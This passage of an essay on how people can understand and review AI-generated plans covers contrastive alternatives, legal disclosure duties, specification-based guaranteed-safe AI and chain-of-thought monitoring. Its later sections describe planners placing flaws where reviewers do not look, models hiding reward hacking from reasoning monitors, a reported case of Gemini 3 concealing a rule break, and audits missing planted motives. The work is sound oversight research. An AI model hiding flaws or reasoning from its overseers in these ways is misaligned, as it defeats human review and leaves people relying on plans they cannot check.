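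A description of the differences also leaves out any fault that the plans share. Chloramine with lime and chloramine with orthophosphate both remove the free chlorine that was probably protecting the lead pipes, so a reviewer who read only the differences would never have come across that step. Lipton's advice to ignore what two cases have in common works well for finding out why a car is smoking, but what two plans have in common can be dangerous. Keeping the old disinfectant would have been a more useful foil for noticing the problem, because it differs from the plan in keeping the free chlorine.

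The reviewer must also think of the foil and express it in the planner's vocabulary. If the planner's description contains nothing about lead, nobody can ask for a plan that releases less of it. Krarup and colleagues suggest that users can sometimes approximate an awkward question with a series of simpler ones. Their random questions could also help a reviewer who has run out of ideas. A program could give the planner hundreds of arbitrary constraints overnight and report any that led to a better plan. It would still find only alternatives made up of actions in the description.

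A plan that settles ten yes-or-no choices is one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, and nobody will compare it with the other 1,023 one at a time. The reviewer therefore has to understand whole classes of plans, and constraints are a good way to do this. If the reviewer insists on keeping a lane open, 512 plans remain. If the cheapest of those costs £1.75 million, the reviewer knows that all 512 cost at least that much. Every alternative differs from the proposal in at least one of the ten choices, so ten questions, each about the plans that reverse a different choice, will cover all 1,023.

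This shortcut depends on the planner finding the cheapest plan in each class, which the bridge planner failed to do even for its original plan. It also compares plans only by the planner's measure. A reviewer who cares about something else might prefer a plan that reverses three choices together, and the costs of the separate changes may not add up to their combined cost. Keeping a lane open, for example, might cost much less if the steel came by river and no lorries blocked the road. Krarup and colleagues contrast their method with one by Rebecca Eifler and others, which describes what holds for every plan of a certain kind. A statement such as "Every plan that keeps a lane open takes at least twelve weeks" is often more useful to a council than one more example.

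### Who chooses the alternatives

A planner that chooses which alternatives the reviewer sees can make almost any plan look good. If the 1,024 plans are ranked from safest to most dangerous, the plan in 1,000th place is still safer than 24 others, so a planner that presents it next to three of those can truthfully call it the safest of the four. The reviewer could understand that comparison perfectly without knowing that 999 plans are safer. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, because patients and the public usually depend on the person making a proposal to tell them what else is possible.

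In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2015), a pregnant woman with diabetes had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about the risk, and the baby was seriously injured. The doctor testified that she kept quiet because most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Although the doctor wasn't acting out of self-interest, the patient still agreed to her plan because she didn't know the case for a caesarean.

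The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Doctors may still recommend what they think best, but they must explain why they prefer it to the other options and make sure the patient knows the considerations for and against each. Patients therefore have something close to a legal right to contrastive understanding.

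The judgment left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors do. A cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who had been in hospital with chest pains, because he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear. He died the day after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision not to, and the court held that this support was enough. The court gave the example of a doctor who judges, with the same kind of support, that four of ten possible treatments are reasonable. The doctor must discuss all four but need not mention the other six, even if the doctor knows that other responsible doctors would recommend them.

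The family's lawyer objected that this "hollows out" the patient's right to choose. The court disagreed, and some of its reasons apply to AI plans too. Somebody has to shorten the list, because a doctor who had to describe treatments they considered unsuitable would be in an odd position, and a patient who heard about all ten might decide less well than one who heard about four. But the decision also means that a patient can understand every option on the list and still not know about the treatment that another doctor in the same hospital would have given. The patient's protection is that a body of other doctors must be willing to defend the omission. That works tolerably well when the omission is an honest error, but it would not work for an AI planner unless somebody independent could judge what the planner had left out.

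American environmental law also makes the proposer's side describe alternatives. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study them before it takes or permits a major action that would significantly affect the environment, but it doesn't have to choose the least harmful one. Since Congress amended the Act in 2023, the agency has had to cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and that meet the "purpose and need" of the proposal. If it considers doing nothing, it must include any environmental harm that would result. The amendments also capped most full studies at 150 pages and two years, and allowed the company behind a project to draft the study under the agency's supervision.

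Two changes in 2025 gave agencies more freedom. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations on how all agencies must carry out these studies, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a Utah railway, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how widely and deeply to examine effects and feasible alternatives.

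Whoever states a project's "purpose and need" has already ruled out some of the alternatives. In the 1990s the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, which ruled out separate sources before the study began. A federal appeals court rejected the study for that reason in 1997, though a court today might be slower to intervene. A reviewer of an AI plan can make the same check without technical knowledge by reading the goal and asking what it excludes. For example, the goal "Repair the bridge by closing it for the shortest possible time" excludes keeping a lane open during the repair.

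### Alternatives from independent planners

In Drexler's open agency, the alternatives would come from several competing models, so no single planner would control the list. A planner could still present its plan beside three bad ones, but it couldn't stop a rival from submitting a good one, and the reviewer would no longer have to think of every alternative. If planners were also rewarded for finding faults in one another's proposals, a planner with information about the safer scaffolding would have an incentive to mention it.

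How much this helps depends on how independent the planners are. If each has a 30% chance of thinking of the safer scaffolding, five independent planners will all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). But if they learned from the same engineering manuals and think of the same things, they may all miss it 70% of the time, as often as one planner would. Models from different companies might do better than five copies of one model, but they probably share much of their training material. If the same reviewers' approvals and rejections have shaped all of them, they may all have learned which options reviewers prefer not to see.

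Independent planners still work from one statement of the goal, so they can't restore an alternative that it excludes unless somebody invites them to question the goal. And if they produce forty plans, a model or person has to choose the three or four that a reviewer can compare, and so has the power the doctor has in *McCulloch*. This is a smaller problem than when a planner never writes the alternatives down, because an auditor can read the discarded plans.

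A legibility rule could require the system to keep every discarded plan with a short reason for rejecting it, and let the reviewer inspect a few at random. If 4 of 36 discarded plans were better than anything on the short list, a reviewer who drew 5 would have about a 47% chance of drawing at least one of the 4. The reviewer would still have to recognise that it was better, which takes some ability to predict each plan's effects.

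## The view that understanding the aim and the limits is enough

On this view, a reviewer needs to understand only what a plan is for and what it must not do. A reviewer who also had to know its steps, rationale, effects and alternatives would have much more to learn, and people often get good results from experts without knowing any of these. A taxi passenger gives an address, perhaps asks the driver to avoid the motorway, and leaves the rest to the driver. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes AI agents in the same way, with people supplying an end goal and constraints and the system finding the means.

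The essay *What Success Might Look Like* gives the example of Alice, who runs a company whose superintelligent AI does research she can't follow. The AI is building a data centre under a mountain range, with equipment unlike anything in use in 2025, but Alice knows what a data centre is for. She directs the work by judging its effects on things she recognises, much as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one. If she had to understand more than this, she would lose the most valuable plans, which are the ones no human could have thought of.

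But the taxi passenger relies on more than the address. They can see when they have arrived, and a driver who misbehaves can lose their licence. The essay assumes that people have solved the technical problems of making AI do what they intend. It also concedes that a human inspector could not catch an AI that meant to deceive them, so other AIs would have to. Anyone who approves only a plan's aim and limits needs something to replace the passenger's protections.

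### Approving a specification instead of a plan

One possible replacement is mathematical proof. In December 2022, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* that people approve a model of the world and a statement of what they want, and that a machine prove that a plan delivers it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalised the idea. Its scheme has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier then checks that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts.

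Suppose the council closes its bridge for repairs and specifies that no more than 10,000 vehicles a day may pass through the village. The village already has 4,000 a day, and the bridge normally carries 8,000. Nobody knows which way the bridge's usual drivers will go, so the world model allows for any route. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way so that the proof has to hold whatever they do. A plan that only closes the bridge fails, because all 8,000 vehicles might go through the village. Adding a barrier that lets at most 6,000 of them through each day would make the plan pass.

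The council doesn't have to read the rest of the plan, or even the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, so people need to understand only that code, the specification and the world model. Davidad thinks people could fully understand a good enough world model but not the best plans made with it. In Go, for example, nobody can fully understand the best play even though the rules are simple.

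A commenter objected that an impressive result may require knowledge people don't have, in which case the dangerous learning happens while the AI builds the world model. Davidad replied that this stage would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering. If he is right, this approach allows plans that are hard to find but rely on known science, though not those Yudkowsky has in mind, which depend on facts people don't know. Others doubt it would allow even the plans that rely on known science. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* found it implausible that anyone could build a provably safe robot factory this way.

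But the ambulance station is on the far side of the river. Once 6,000 vehicles have gone through, the barrier stops ambulances too, and the plan still meets the specification. A reviewer who studied the plan might also have missed this, but omissions from a specification are especially dangerous because the planner searches for anything that satisfies it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary cases may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. Translating a request into logic can also introduce errors, in which case, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), the planner "will faithfully optimize for the wrong task".

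The world model can also be wrong. If Washington's specification had limited lead at the tap, a proof might still have approved chloramine, because the accepted theory assumed a different crust inside the pipes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, the guarantee holds in the real world with a probability of at least

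(1 − ε)ⁿ

So the guarantee, like a reviewer's forecast, becomes less reliable as the plan gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

Another advantage of specifications is that people can reuse them. Once the council has added a line about ambulances, every later plan has to satisfy it. Davidad wants to write down only enough of what people value to rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a basic standard of living. He compares this to how laws have gradually drawn clear lines around things that are definitely bad.

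### Whether people can judge a specification

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell a safe specification from an unsafe one. They gave 62 people short formal rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 cases, participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow them. They got 45% right on average, compared with about a third for guessing. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference.

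When the rules allowed a loss, participants were wrong more often than right, because they were inclined to approve. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. The opponents in the game never moved, and no formula had more than 49 symbols, so a real specification would probably be much harder to judge. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications like these, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

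Experts also miss flaws in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an automated test found that a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri argues more broadly that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because only the user knows what they meant.

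Concrete cases seem to help more than formulas. Lahiri reports a study of 15 professional developers who used TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs and finds inputs for which their outputs differ. TiCoder then shows the user a possible output and asks whether it is right. Developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it. A similar system could ask the council, "The barrier has closed for the day and an ambulance arrives. Should it open?" Davidad proposes AI services that look for outcomes people would hate even though they satisfy everything people have asked for so far.

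Other researchers have tried to make specifications easier to read. *FlowCheck* (2026) describes a language for people who don't program. It covers only what they can see in an app, such as its buttons and the information that moves between screens. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students with relevant training rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. But the students only rated the specifications, and high ratings don't show that they would have noticed a missing line.

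Dalrymple took his idea to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has backed it with £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, from early 2024, set out the original plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would fully understand what another AI does in the world and keep it within agreed limits. So a machine would have done much of the understanding. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that the programme would stop funding specialised AI models because general ones were improving so quickly. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency later cancelled a planned second phase on physical systems such as energy grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity.

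Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new plan from May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will have to audit these carefully. The programme is also looking for ways to let people affected by a specification help decide which risks are acceptable, since a proof can't settle that.

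### What each person needs to know

The bridge engineer and the head of the village school don't need to understand the repair plan in the same way. Zhu and colleagues argue that a materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new energy technology well enough for their own responsibilities, though neither could do the other's job. But whether an explanation is true doesn't depend on the role of the person hearing it, so an explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false.

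In one of Zhu and colleagues' invented examples, a material for storing energy slowly degrades, and two explanations fit the records. The scientists need to know why the data can't distinguish between them and what observation would. The operators need to know the approved limits and recognise when a strange reading calls for a specialist. In another example, a community chooses between producing more energy and preserving more land. Participants can take the forecasts as given, but they should be able to describe the trade-off for an option they haven't seen before and explain fairly why someone might choose differently. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested any of this on real people.

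They want each requirement to specify who must understand what, how deeply, with what help, and what would count as evidence of that understanding. This would make a legibility rule much more precise. For example, "The reviewer must understand the plan" might become "the duty operator must be able to interpret an unfamiliar pH reading with the manual open, and say when to call the chemist".

But whoever divides up the roles must know in advance what knowledge the decision will need. A requirement for the Washington Aqueduct's chemists would probably have covered only the treatment plants, because the Aqueduct owned no pipes in the city. The chemists could have met it without thinking about the crust in a customer's lead pipe. People in narrow roles therefore need to know the limits of their knowledge, and somebody has to check that the roles together cover everything the decision needs.

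### Understanding that nobody has alone

Davidad also relies on people in different roles combining what they know, since he says only that "a collection of humans" would understand the world model. He proposes a system that records who has reviewed each part, where reviewers defer to one another, and where they have agreed to disagree.

Each member still has to understand their own part of the plan, what it assumes about the other parts, and whom to ask about them. One way to test the group is to ask a question that no member can answer alone, such as "What happens to the school run if the repairs overrun and high winds stop the ferry?" The engineer knows about the repairs, the ferry operator about the wind, and the head teacher about the children. The group passes if its members can find one another and work out an answer before the council votes.

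Zhu and colleagues require that people can find and use the answer, not only that a shared file contains it. They also expect the group to keep this ability when members leave. Before a new team takes over, it should have to show that it can explain the limits of what it has inherited, bring in the right specialists and list the open questions, since receiving the documents doesn't prove that it can.

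A group of reviewers can still miss a problem because each member may assume that another has checked for it. In Washington, the EPA had published a general warning about disinfectants and corrosion and was also supervising the city's water. The knowledge was available, but nobody seems to have connected the warning with the old lead pipes in time, so the group couldn't be said to understand the plan.

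### When the aim itself is wrong

Critics of all these arrangements reply that a person who can't follow a plan can't notice that its aim was badly stated. A speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a much stricter rule. Before any consequential action, such as a large payment or a dismissal, an AI would need approval from a person who really understands its rationale, benefits and drawbacks. The AI might first have to teach that person the background and quiz them. The speaker admits this would slow things down, and worries that regulators would restrict AI so much that people would lose many of its benefits.

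*Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026) gives a reason to follow the work even if machines check it perfectly. It is about software, where projects go through many rounds and people need to understand the current version to think of what to do next. The same applies to the bridge, where a councillor may ask for an ambulance lane after seeing how the barrier works, but would have no reason to after reading only "specification met".

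*What Success Might Look Like* discusses a comic sketch where clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The essay argues that the clients' mistake was specifying lines instead of explaining what they wanted them for. That seems fair, but the clients also can't understand why the expert objects, so they keep repeating the request. The essay acknowledges that people sometimes have to get involved in the details, with the AI's help, until they can break the problem into parts they can judge.

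The critics are right that people often discover what they want by looking at particulars, but these needn't be the steps of the plan. A councillor who had never read the plan would see the mistake if asked about the ambulance at the barrier. However, software can generate that question only if its world model distinguishes ambulances from other vehicles. That is a good reason for somebody who knows the village to read the plan itself, even after a machine has proved that the plan stays within the limits.

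### Relying on someone else's explanation

Nobody can check everything, so reviewers have to accept some things on another person's word. Whether they still understand the plan depends on what they accept. The reviewer who worked out the village's traffic from the ferry's capacity understands the forecast, even if they took the capacity figure on the ferry company's word. A reviewer who simply accepts the conclusion that "the village will cope" can't say what it depends on.

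The reviewer also needs a good reason to believe the source. Zhu and colleagues distinguish whether the evidence supports an explanation from whether the listener understands it. In 2000 an expert could have taught a reviewer exactly why, in theory, a high pH should keep lead out of the water. The reviewer might have passed any quiz on that theory, but would still not have understood Washington's pipes, because the theory assumed the wrong crust.

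An AI system's explanation raises the same two questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest pairing a complex AI model with a simpler one that people can explore, and comparing their predictions. If their predictions agree, the simple model is a fair summary of the complex one, but both could still be wrong about the world. Davidad is stricter about specifications. He would let AI assistants help people read them, but not give people a summary to read instead, because language models often say untrue things.

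In Alice's world, AIs from another company question her assistant about its plans before it briefs her. That helps only if they don't share its blind spots. Litt reads an AI-written explanation of AI-written code, and won't send the code on until he has passed the five-question quiz at the end. The quiz is a sensible check on whether he has taken in the explanation, but if the same AI writes both, the quiz is unlikely to reveal anything the explanation left out.

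A reviewer can safely accept a proof even from a source they distrust, because a small program that people understand can check the proof. Ammann adds that an outsider also needs good reason to think the proof is about the system in front of them. Even then, the council would know that the barrier keeps traffic within the limit but not why, like the child who knows only that faulty wiring caused the fire.

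## Whether it matters why the planner chose the plan

Suppose the council asks why the repair plan includes a barrier, and the planner answers that the barrier keeps traffic in the village below 10,000 vehicles a day. A machine has proved that this is true, but the planner included the barrier because councils had approved most of its earlier plans that had one. So the rationale is sound but isn't why the planner chose the plan. Some people think a reviewer can safely ignore the planner's real reason, while others think it may be the most important thing the reviewer could find out.

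Philosophers distinguish justifying reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on them, from motivating reasons, which are whatever the person acted on. In Immanuel Kant's 1785 example, a shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would never notice a higher one. Fairness justifies the price, but the shopkeeper may charge it only because a reputation for honesty is good for business.

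Justifying and motivating reasons can also differ when nobody is being selfish. The people responsible for Washington's water relied on lime because they believed that a high pH would keep lead out of the water. They stated this belief openly, but it was mistaken, so it didn't justify the choice.

To identify an AI planner's reasons, a reviewer only needs to ask which changes in the situation would have led it to a different plan, without settling whether it has motives in the way a shopkeeper does. In the loan experiment, changing only the applicant's nationality changed the model's decisions, so nationality was one of its reasons, although its summaries never mentioned it. Likewise, if the planner would have dropped the barrier for a council that disliked barriers, regardless of the effect on traffic, then approval was its reason for the barrier.

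### The case for ignoring motives

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts out of duty or hopes to be paid. The person is saved in both cases. Similarly, the traffic in the village depends on the barrier and the drivers, not on why anyone proposed the barrier.

Scientists judge ideas separately from their origins. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but other chemists could test the idea against how benzene behaves.

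Thinking about motives can also mislead a reviewer. Everyone involved in Washington seems to have wanted safe water, and knowing this would only have made a reviewer more comfortable with the lime. A firm that sells barriers has an interest in recommending one, but it may also know more about barriers than anyone else in the county, in which case a council that ignored its advice would be worse off. Reviewers can't observe motives, and guessing at them takes time away from checks they can do properly, such as counting vehicles.

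### Motive as evidence about the unseen part

A reviewer who can check what matters in a plan doesn't need to know why the planner chose it, just as a customer who counts their change doesn't need to know why the shopkeeper is honest. But the planner's motive matters when the reviewer can't check, as the shopkeeper's does to a child who can't tell whether a price is fair. A shopkeeper who cares only about reputation may charge the child fairly when other customers are watching and cheat the child when the shop is empty.

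Every reviewer is in the child's position for some part of a long plan, and for everything the planner decides after approval. If the ferry breaks down in the third week, the planner may have to propose a change within hours. A planner that chose the barrier to protect the village will look for another way to do that, while one that chose it because councils approve of barriers will look for something else that councils approve of.

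The planner's reasons can affect how likely a reviewer is to catch a flaw. In an invented example, a plan has 20 places where a flaw could be, and the reviewer has time to inspect 15 of them and always recognises a flaw when they look at it. A flaw that got there by accident is equally likely to be in any of the 20, so the reviewer catches it 75% of the time. If the planner knows which five places the reviewer will skip and puts the flaw in one of them, the reviewer never catches it.

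The reviewer does exactly the same work in both cases, but a clean inspection means something different. Suppose that one plan in five contains a flaw, whoever made it. If flaws occur by accident, then after finding nothing in 15 places the reviewer can lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

If the planner uses the blind spots, the chance of a flaw is still 20%, because the inspection would have been clean with or without one. A reviewer who thinks that one planner in ten does this should put the chance of a flaw at about 7.5%. A clean inspection should also raise their estimate of the chance that this planner uses the blind spots from 10% to 11.6%, since planners that do so always pass.

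Ignoring the planner's motives does little harm if the planner makes only honest errors, but it is a serious mistake if the planner has adapted to its reviewers. This adaptation doesn't require malice, since training on reviewers' approvals can leave flaws where reviewers don't look.

### Choosing the checks at random

The reviewer can remove the planner's advantage by waiting until the plan is final and then choosing the 15 places at random. Each place then has a 75% chance of being inspected, so knowing the reviewer's habits no longer helps the planner. A planner that hides one flaw in each of three plans will get all three past the reviewer less than 2% of the time.

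This supports the people who would ignore motives, because the reviewer now does equally well against either planner and doesn't need to know which one they have. However, some flaws are still hard to catch. The table gives the reviewer's chance of catching different kinds, including flaws that are harmful only in combination, which the reviewer can see only by inspecting both places.

| Where the flaw is | Same 15 places every time | 15 places drawn by lot |
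|---|---|---|
| One place, by accident | 75% | 75% |
| One place that the planner knows the reviewer skips | 0% | 75% |
| Two places, by accident, harmful only together | 55% | 55% |
| Two places, harmful only together, at least one of which the planner knows the reviewer skips | 0% | 55% |
| One place that no reviewer can understand | 0% | 0% |

If one of the 20 places contains machine instructions that nobody can follow, inspecting it achieves nothing. A planner that has adapted to random checks will tend to produce plans with flaws in such places, so its reasons still matter for the parts of a plan that the reviewer can't understand.

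Random checks also make less use of what an experienced reviewer knows. Honest errors tend to cluster, for example where two contractors' work meets. Suppose 90% of them are in the reviewer's 15 favourite places to check. Always checking those places catches 90% of honest errors but none of the flaws a planner has deliberately put elsewhere, while choosing places at random catches 75% of both. The two methods do equally well if one flaw in six is deliberate, since 90% of five-sixths is 75%. The reviewer should choose at random if the deliberate share is higher than that, and otherwise keep to the favourite places. Even deciding how to inspect a plan therefore requires some estimate of what kind of planner made it.

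### Whether written reasoning shows the planner's reasons

An obvious place to look for an AI planner's reasons is the text it writes while working on the plan. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. The text is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that the reasoning a model gives for an answer may not be why it chose that answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are long obsolete, and they wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to.

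Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers slipped hints about the answer into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to fit a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

Both teams knew what had changed the answer because they had planted it themselves. Tests like these can prove that the reasoning left something out, but not that it was complete. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can read a model's internal calculations well enough to compare them with its written reasoning.

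Many researchers have therefore turned to monitorability, which is roughly how well someone watching a system can catch it misbehaving. Reasoning can leave out a lot and still be useful for this, as long as it includes the incriminating parts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Naru News reports that, for one way of cheating on programming tasks, a monitor caught 60% of cases from the actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

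*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case in which the model recognised a clear rule and a way to obey it, broke the rule anyway, and hid this from the user. It discussed the concealment in its reasoning, but a reviewer who saw only the finished answer would have missed all of this.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use an AI grader to score written reasoning from 0 to 4 on each of two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer without working out any difficult steps themselves. A complete proof in a language the reader doesn't know has full coverage but no legibility, and muddled reasoning in plain English can be perfectly legible.

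To check the grader, the researchers damaged good examples of reasoning, for instance by putting them into code or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as expected. They then graded five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, using only questions the models answered correctly. All five averaged above 95% on both measures. The reasoning had occasional gaps. For example, some answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS never appeared in its reasoning.

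Emmons and colleagues make clear that neither score measures faithfulness. The planner's argument for the barrier would get full marks on both, because anyone can follow it and it contains everything needed to conclude that the barrier will work. But it isn't why the planner chose the barrier. Coverage concerns whether the reasoning justifies the answer, much like the rationale that a reader reconstructs from a proof.

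We need a further argument to get from there to the planner's actual reasons. If a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps, the written steps must have helped produce the answer. On an easy task, the model may find the answer some other way and write a justification afterwards. Emmons and colleagues therefore chose hard questions. They also warn that their scores describe how models reason by default, not how they would reason if they were trying to evade a monitor.

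### How the picture changed in 2026

The argument from hard tasks weakens as models improve, because they stop needing written steps for tasks that once required them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of this in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without any written working, solve problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. In the study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

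OpenAI's findings have moved in the same direction. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests, and the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reported reassuring results. Most models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not make monitorability materially worse. Developers could also replace a model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model would do the task as well and be easier to monitor, but would need more computing power.

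In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. None did so more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI called this good news, since a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it.

By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over that reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

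Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, wrote in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody had known because the benchmark didn't exist when the model came out. In AISI's tests, as 凤凰网科技 reports, recent models were better than older ones at omitting what researchers told them to omit, but they had trouble continuing to do so when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

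*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that the ability to read a model's reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when safety researchers said in September 2026 that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, Pachocki warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

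### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make written reasoning less informative without making the model any more capable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng quotes.

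The run was small and was not part of any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in hacking-related words, taken alone, would have given the false impression that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly level, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop.

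A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did. The reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the original 100 and left out 11. By the end, it would have mentioned 80 out of 126 and left out 46. A reviewer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned would have seen a slight improvement, while the number left out had roughly quadrupled.

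One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. Naru News reports that when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating. Cheating became more common in the small run, but in both cases the reasoning became a worse guide to whether the model was cheating.

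This creates a difficulty for a legibility rule. Written reasoning is useful evidence partly because nobody has trained the model to make it acceptable to readers. A reviewer may reasonably reject a plan because the reasoning reveals a bad motive. But if developers then train the planner on such rejections, they risk doing deliberately what Google did by accident. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that developers should prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal.

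Reasoning can be worth reading even if it leaves a lot out. In the example of the 20 places, a reviewer who always checked the same 15 caught none of the flaws that the planner had put in the other five. If the reviewer could also read the planner's reasoning, and it mentioned such flaws as often as the reasoning in Google's run mentioned shortcuts, they would catch about 89% of them at the start of training and 64% at the end. A real planner's reasoning might reveal far fewer of them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as it is for this reviewer.

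### Other evidence of a planner's reasons

For *Loss of Oversight*, a report published in May 2026, AISI interviewed 25 experts and examined five sources of evidence about AI systems: written reasoning, behaviour, internal calculations, the design of a system's memory, and training for honesty. AISI found that existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but identified more than twenty ways they could stop working.

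Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations, so it could in principle find a reason that the model never writes down. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes researchers asking the model to prove an inequality that can't be proved. An internal signal that they associate with desperation rose as the model repeatedly failed, then fell sharply when it settled on a trivial shortcut. This is a clue to why the model took the shortcut, and the finished proof would not contain it. But the signal may only have accompanied the real cause, and the researchers had to know which signal to look for. Even with descriptions of a model's activations, Anthropic's auditor usually missed a planted motive, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a plan has no hidden motive.

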